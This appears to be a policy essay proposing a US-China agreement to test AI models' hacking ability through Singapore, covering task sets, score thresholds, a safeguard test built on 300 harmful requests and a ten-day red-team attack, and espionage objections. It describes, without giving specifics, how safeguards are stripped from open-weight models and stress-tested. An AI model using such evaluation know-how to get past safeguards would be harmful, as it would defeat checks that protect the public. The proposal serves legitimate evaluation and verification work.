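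The wording is harder on Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open-weight models. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the model can comply only by staying below 40%. Beijing might accept this in return for something such as access to chips, but it would be better to argue about that before the signing than after the first test.

The two sides could have Singapore's institute run both models on a guarded cluster, while CAISI and CAICT write the tasks and observe. CAICT suits the job better than CnAISDA because it has its own testers. The CAC would co-sign for the Chinese developer to confirm that the testers got the agreed access. The US government would have to license the transfer of the American model in advance and promise in writing not to interrupt the test.

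CAISSI and CAICT each write 200 tasks and publish a hash of them, so neither can change its tasks later. They first try both sets on an open-weight model to check that they are equally hard. In the real test, a developer that scores over ten points higher on its own country's set has probably seen those tasks, since chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

| Share of the 400 tasks solved, safeguards off | What follows |
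|---|---|
| 35% or less | The developer may release the model, even with open weights |
| Between 35% and 45% | The testers use 400 more tasks, and 40% of the combined total is the limit |
| 45% or more | The developer may release the model only behind safeguards that pass |

The middle band allows for chance variation in scores. A model that could solve 40% of all such tasks would score 35% or less on a set of 400 only about 2% of the time. With only 40 tasks, the number in the public hacking test Cybench, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so the threshold would mean very little.

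The choice of prompt can change a score by more than chance does, as the SQuAD2.0 scores showed. CAISSI and CAICT would therefore each tune a set-up on practice tasks, Singapore would run both, and the higher score would count. A hostile institute could not easily abuse this rule. A computer checks whether each attack worked, so an institute that raised the score would only be helping to find out what the model can do.

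The safeguard test has two parts. In the first, testers submit 300 agreed harmful requests, and the system fails if any get through. If none do, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of requests of that kind would. Real attackers change their requests when they are blocked, so in the second part a human team attacks the system for ten days. The system fails if the team finds a method that works across most requests.

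The agreement allows three findings: kept, broken, or undetermined with a reason. A finding of "kept" might state that the model with a given hash solved 31% of the tasks on a given date, and that the testers did not look for models the developer had not declared. Singapore sends each finding to both developers and both governments at the same hour, at least a week before the planned launch, and publishes it on a fixed day. CAISSI and CAICT may attach a dissent but cannot delay publication. Canada's institute, in a paper summarised by UK AISI, argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks, and the same approach would work here.

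Either developer or either government may appeal a finding within three working days and have an agreed panel check the logs. The relying party needs this right at least as much as the tested developer does, because a broken test environment lowers the score and so favours release. An appealed finding still comes out on the fixed day, marked as under appeal.

Suppose the American model solves 52% of the tasks and therefore needs safeguards. None of the 300 requests gets past them and the ten-day attack fails, so the developer may sell access. The Chinese model solves 37%, and the second set of tasks brings its combined score to 38%, so its developer may publish the weights. Each company now knows that its rival's next product met the agreed terms when it was tested, but not what else the rival is keeping in-house. Over the following year, Singapore has to use ordinary customer accounts to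 check that the American safeguards are still on.

The agreement also needs terms for withdrawal and suspension. A developer's promise should bind for 60 days after it gives notice, because a developer that could withdraw and publish a dangerous model the same day would not be much restrained. If a government blocks a test, as the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, the other developer might wait 14 days and then treat its own promise as suspended. For open-weight models, the testers have to finish before the launch, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

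### The espionage objection

Officials in both countries could object that any such access would help the other side's spies. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok report. An American official who believes the accusation will see a Chinese tester as another spy. A Chinese official who shares Chen Yixin's concerns would take the same view of CAISSI.

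The cyber agreement would limit what either side could collect. Neither CAISSI nor CAICT would handle the rival's weights, and Singapore could keep the transcripts and pass on only scores, though each rival would then depend more on Singapore's honesty. Several hundred answers are also far fewer than a distiller can collect as an ordinary customer, although these would be unusually sensitive because the safeguards would be off.

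Defenders of inspection can add that refusing it does not keep spies out. Each government's intelligence services will try to get into the other's laboratories anyway, so the harm from an inspection is only what the inspector learns beyond what those services would have found out. Testing a model's hacking ability may add little harm, but showing an inspector a company's defences could add a great deal. I think the objection is right about security inspections, and a first agreement should leave them out.

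Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to very large computing projects and might require several parties to approve any enforcement. Many of the technologies they describe are not ready, so an official would have good grounds for refusing mutual inspection today. It would be harder to justify refusing to show the other side how a sandbox works, or refusing to let Singapore run 400 hacking tasks on a model due for sale the following week.
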